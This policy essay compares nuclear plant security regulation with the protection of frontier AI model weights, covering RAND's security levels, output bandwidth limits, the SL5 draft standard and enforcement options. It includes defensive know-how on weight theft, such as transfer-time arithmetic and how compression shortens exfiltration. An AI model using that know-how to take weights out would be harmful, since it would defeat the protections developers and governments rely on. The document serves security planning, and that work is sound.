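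In its 2024 report, RAND judged that SL5, its level for security against the most capable states, was not yet achievable and would probably need help from the national security community. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, makes the case in more detail and proposes a two- to three-year programme coordinated by the White House. The government would share anti-tamper technology that it has sometimes withheld, give key company staff security clearances, and warn developers of foreign plots against them. It would also develop stricter background checks. These might need exceptions to employment law, and Nevo cites the NRC's rules as a precedent.

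The largest proposal is to build new facilities. According to Nevo, no existing facility can make full use of a frontier model while protecting it from a state's top-priority operations. The government would begin with a feasibility study and small prototypes that can run models but not train them, then build full-scale data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would own the facilities and operate them through partnerships with companies, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. The NRC rejected federal guards partly because they would divide command within a privately run plant. A government-owned site could avoid that problem by having one command from the start.

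Nevo doubts that companies would do enough on their own. A developer bears only part of the harm from a breach, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. The same incentives would affect any debate about what is "reasonable" for a developer to defend against, since companies would save money by persuading a regulator that stopping foreign states is the government's job. GAO's advice to keep threat analysts away from industry lobbying would apply at least as strongly to AI.

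Nevo recommends developing these defences now and deciding later whether to use them all, so that security doesn't have to slow AI development in the meantime. The weakness of this plan is that a developer may discover that a model is dangerous only after training it, when a state may already have copied the weights.

Physical force gets much less attention. RAND's list of ways to reach the weights includes armed break-in and military takeover, alongside quieter methods such as planting a device or evading access controls. Nevo reprints the list without discussing break-ins or takeovers, though the plan would give the Defense Department a role in guarding the proposed data centres. Under a division like the nuclear one, a developer's guards could reasonably be responsible for stopping a small armed group, while a military takeover would clearly be the government's job.

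Excusing AI developers from stopping state hackers would be harder to defend than excusing nuclear plants from stopping aircraft attacks. The Ninth Circuit accepted the aircraft exclusion because other agencies were already guarding against attacks from the air and plants had ways to limit the damage. Nevo's programme lists protections that the government would still have to build or extend to AI developers. Developers would also be less able to limit the damage, because they have no equivalent of emergency cooling once a thief has a working copy of the weights.

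### Who draws the line for AI

AI developers have largely decided for themselves which attackers they must stop. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the ASL-3 security standard covered criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It left out state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. When Anthropic first applied the standard, to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it also left out sophisticated insiders.

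Anthropic's reason for excluding those states differed from the NRC's. It expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm, a reason that did not depend on whether a company could stop them. By that logic, the exclusion should end once a model would be useful to a state, even if the company still has no adequate defence. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In explaining the change, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 would need government help.

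Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels directly. Nevo criticised version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), since revised, for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is too weak to stop crime syndicates or insiders. Version 2.0 recommended higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Developers can therefore disagree about which dangers justify stopping attackers, as well as which attackers matter.

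The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) requires a company that signs its safety and security chapter to define a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must include non-state outside attackers, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, and it must take account of its models' current and likely future capabilities. The code does not name foreign governments, so whether a developer must defend against them depends largely on whether it expects them to attack, a judgement the NRC does not leave to its licensees.

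## Building to the threat and testing the defence

Once the NRC has decided which attacker a site must stop and approved the licensee's plans for stopping it, inspectors check that the site follows those plans. At least once every three years, the NRC also stages a force-on-force exercise, in which mock attackers try to get into the plant and simulate destroying vital equipment. The agency introduced this cycle in 2004, and Congress made it law in 2005.

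### Detection, delay and response

A power plant site has three zones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). The outermost is a buffer that the owner controls. Inside it is a protected area, open only to some employees and monitored visitors, and then a vital area with further barriers. No barrier has to hold forever. Each one only has to slow the attackers enough for the guards to stop them before they finish. The defence is fast enough if:

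time the attackers still need when the alarm sounds > time the guards need to respond

Suppose attackers need ten minutes to get from the fence to a set of pumps and wreck them, and guards need four minutes to get into position. If an alarm on the fence goes off, the guards have six minutes to spare. If that alarm fails and the first one to work is on a door the attackers reach after eight minutes, the guards arrive two minutes too late. A thicker fence wouldn't help in that case, because delaying attackers is only useful after someone has noticed them.

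The guards must also defeat the attackers. Security engineers often estimate a defence's chance of success by multiplying the chance that guards arrive in time by the chance that they then stop the attackers. If those chances are 90 and 80 percent, the defence works 72 percent of the time. The chance of stopping the attackers depends partly on how many guards are on duty. Critics have called the required minimum of ten too few. The industry answered that its 65 sites employed more than 5,000 guards, or about 75 each, but those guards were spread across several shifts.

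Plants treat cyber security more like a checklist. The agency's inspector general, NRC OIG (2026), found that 54 of the 55 operating plants had written their cyber plans from the same industry template, which lists 147 controls. NRC inspectors check that plants comply with the cyber rules. The shared template makes inspection easier, but any weakness in it would probably affect nearly every plant.

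### What the mock attacks found

The NRC also ran mock attacks before 2001, under its Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation programme. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* compares these exercises to a sophisticated game of laser tag. By 1998 the programme had covered 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of the 57, NRC evaluators found significant weaknesses that could have allowed a real attack to damage the reactor core.

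Later results look much better. In 2012 the NRC carried out 23 force-on-force inspections, and the attackers destroyed or disabled a complete "target set", the group of equipment they needed to hit, in only one exercise. POWER, an energy trade magazine, reported that defenders failed to protect target set components effectively in one of 23 exercises in 2014.

These figures count different things, so they don't show that the failure rate fell from about half to one in 23. Eleven of the 23 inspections in 2012 found some deficiency, which is also about half, though the NRC rated nearly all the findings as low significance. The attackers had also changed, because the NRC strengthened the design basis threat in 2003. Future results may be hard to compare too, because in 2024 NRC staff began reassessing their procedure for grading security findings, and the agency is looking for ways to make inspections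 less burdensome.

Mock attacks are also a small part of the inspection programme. In 2023, 18 of the 184 security inspections were force-on-force, according to Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024).

Critics object that plants know when the mock attack is coming. The NRC gives them several weeks' notice, which it says they need to arrange safety precautions and a second team of guards to protect the plant during the exercise. That is a good reason for some notice, but it means the exercise tests prepared guards, while a real attacker would try to find them unprepared.

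Critics also questioned who supplied the attackers. In 2004 the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute hired the security company Wackenhut to provide the mock attack force. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants, so the attackers would often face their own colleagues. GAO told Congress that year that this raised questions about the force's independence. The NRC replied that its own staff plan the attacks and judge the results. This limits the problem, but an inspector may still be unable to tell when an attacker is holding back slightly.

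### How RAND assigns a measure to a level

RAND's benchmarks for protecting model weights also start from the attacker. On its feasibility scale, a score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of succeeding with an attack, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. If a measure blocks an attack, RAND adds it at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack.

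| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defence enters at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Training an agent to get hired by the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Gaining leverage over the company, for example by investing in it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |

The insider threat programme therefore begins at SL3 and investor vetting at SL4. RAND applied the rule flexibly, adjusting the lists over several rounds with experts, partly so that one measure would still work if another failed.

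An attack can still succeed at a score of 1. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65 percent. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds, but its threshold applies to a single operation. A developer that expects many attackers of the same kind may therefore need some measures earlier than the benchmark suggests.

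### What the higher levels add

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, encryption and hardware security keys. From SL3 on, the measures become more specific to weights and much more disruptive. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Set-ups physically separate from other systems | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that run the model but cannot output its weights |
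| Access | At most 20 people can copy the weights | No one person or pair can reach the machines without further approval | Nobody works on the system alone |
| Output | One option limits researchers' own code to under 1 percent of the weights' size a year | Hardware limits all continuous connections, for example to 5 percent a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
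| Staff | Background checks, and screening every six months for people with access | A reliability programme like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel | Physical protection for senior officials and people with sensitive access |
| Testing | An elite outside team gets the code, the system design and employee credentials | The outside team has experience with foreign intelligence services, and testers try to smuggle data out | A dedicated team hunts for unknown software flaws |

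RAND calls a layer independent if it would hold even after every other layer had failed. If independent layers each had a one in ten chance of failing, two would both fail once in 100 attacks, and four would all fail once in 10,000. Real layers are rarely that independent, since a single bribed administrator might be able to switch off several.

The SL4 staff programme is a direct borrowing from nuclear security, though from the Defense Department and not the NRC.

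RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The SL4 and SL5 benchmarks are therefore a compromise between these views.

### How a limit on output buys time

The output limits are the closest thing in RAND's benchmarks to a nuclear plant's barriers, because they slow down a thief who has already got in. The time needed to copy weights over a network is:

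seconds = 8 × size in bytes / rate in bits per second

Two terabytes of weights take about 4.4 hours to copy out at 1 gigabit per second, and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. If the security team notices the theft after three days, the thief has all the weights at the faster rate but only about 16 percent at the slower one. The limit on outbound bandwidth needs to be in hardware because an intruder who controls the computers could turn off a software limit.

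Cutting a connection takes moments, so a developer's response time is essentially the time it takes to notice the theft. An armed assault is obvious within minutes, but advanced hackers usually stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND. A delay of 18.5 days offers little protection against them. RAND's example for SL4 is far stricter. Five percent of two terabytes a year is 100 gigabytes, or about 25 kilobits per second, which is slower than a 1990s dial-up modem. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years.

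A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights first. Brown and Mazeika found in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that compression designed for theft could shrink a model up to sixteenfold with little loss. That would cut 18.5 days to 28 hours, and 20 years to 15 months. RAND also warns that a quarter of the weights could be enough to provide dangerous capabilities in some designs, and advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their full size. Since compression alone may achieve more than that, developers should probably use a larger margin.

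By the same arithmetic, a thief could use SL5's allowance of 50 gigabytes a month to take a compressed two-terabyte model in two and a half months. But several people have to review and approve each transfer, so the thief would also have to get past them.

Serving customers is the other difficulty. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* describes output limits as a backstop that gives a security team time to react. An estimate in the discussion of that post puts OpenAI's text output at about a terabyte a day, roughly the size of a frontier model. That requires about 93 megabits per second, so a total limit of 10 megabits per second would block most of the company's legitimate traffic. Splitting the service between ten sites would bring each one under the limit, but each site would hold another copy of the weights to protect. The post suggests compressing the text before it leaves,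 because text shrinks more than weights do, and then tightening the limit. Heavy traffic also helps the defender, because a thief who used the whole connection would cut off customers, and somebody would notice.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Judging by the numbers, the answer seems to depend on what the model is for. A tight limit is plausible for a model that only a company's own researchers use, but much harder to impose on one that serves the public.

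Limiting a network connection does not stop someone from walking out with a drive. RAND deals with this separately, through searches for unauthorised devices at SL3 and a ban on bringing digital devices near the weights at SL4. A limit also does not stop distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers as an ordinary customer and trains a new model to imitate them.

### A draft standard for SL5

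In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists, published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft is written as a set of additions to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, and concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

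The draft puts a company's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Any larger transfer must travel on encrypted physical media. The buildings meet the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, with shielding against radio leaks. At least two cleared people must be present at all times.

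A model on such a network could not serve the public directly. The draft's main use case is a company that is close to automating its own AI research and whose models are worth more for that research than as a source of customer revenue. Output limits conflict much less with customer traffic in this case, but a developer that also sells access to the same model would need another arrangement for the copies its customers use.

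Much remains unfinished. The draft requires an output limit but doesn't give a number. It also requires chips that protect the weights even if the computer around them is compromised, which current commercial chips do only in part. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on a secure area in the main processor, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues also do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data.

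The biggest departure from the nuclear model is that the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility, whereas a nuclear licensee cannot approve its own security plan. The draft lists self-certification as an open question, and it should be near the top of the list.

### Where developers stand

Developers do not publish enough for outsiders to work out which level they have reached. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk given that May, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, and that some others were much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, so she knows the companies well but also has a reason to stress how far they have to go. The estimate is her own, and after a year and a half it may well be out of date.

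If she was right, most developers in 2025 could stop opportunistic hackers but could not yet be confident of stopping a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee. They were also two or three levels below what RAND thinks is necessary against the most capable states.

### Who checks the defence

A year after its report on weights, RAND returned to enforcement in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). The report studies seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, then sketches three systems for AI and a fourth option based on voluntary cooperation.

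Their strictest option closely resembles nuclear regulation. Congress would create an institute within the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk models would register them and submit security plans, which the institute would review, approve and inspect. The government would run penetration tests, in which hired or government hackers try to break in. It could order corrections, impose rising penalties, publicise violations and suspend a company's operations. A milder option would apply only to companies seeking to sell to the federal government. In another, an industry body would certify its members after outside assessors audited them.

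Mitch and colleagues rate the strictest option highest for security and compliance, and worst for the burden on industry. These ratings are informed judgements based on case studies and interviews. Comparing seven industries with different assets and attackers cannot show which system prevents the most thefts, especially since successful thefts may stay secret.

Some outside testing already exists. Irregular, for example, sells mock attacks, security assessments and audits to frontier developers and governments. But there was still no agreement on what a good test involves when *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) was written. The experts consulted for the paper ranked specifications for top-tier mock attacks second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. *AI Security Priorities* discloses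 that several of its authors work for Irregular, and acknowledges that the company could profit if others adopt these recommendations. The recommendations seem sensible anyway, but a tester that depends on developers for its income has a conflict of interest much like Wackenhut's. The NRC responded to that problem by planning and judging the exercises itself, and government penetration tests would do something similar for AI.

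The public also learns more about nuclear security tests. The law requires the NRC to report the results of each security response inspection to Congress and to include an unclassified version. The NRC (2026) sent its report for 2025 in June. An AI regulator could likewise publish how many developers failed without describing how the testers got in.

Mock thefts of weights would be easier to stage than mock assaults in some ways. Testers can try to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size, so no real weights are at risk. They can repeat the test as often as they like, without warning. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes software that continually tries to reach the outside world from inside the protected set-up. RAND also sets a stricter pass mark, counting the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system, even if the weights were never in danger.

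Simulating the strongest attackers is harder. A mock assault team can come fairly close to the force that a nuclear plant must defeat, because the attack is short and the force is small, but nobody will hire 1,000 people for several years to imitate an OC5 operation. As a partial substitute, RAND suggests giving testers source code, system designs and employee credentials, which a real attacker might spend months acquiring. This can reveal many weaknesses, but passing the test doesn't show that a developer could stop a state with secret techniques the testers don't have.

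A regulator also needs an effective remedy when a developer fails a test. After a poor force-on-force exercise, a nuclear licensee must promptly add protection. The power to suspend an AI company's operations would put heavy pressure on it, but closing the service to customers would not make the weights any harder to steal. A suspension order would therefore need to require the company to take the weights offline, which would be practical while it had no customers to serve.
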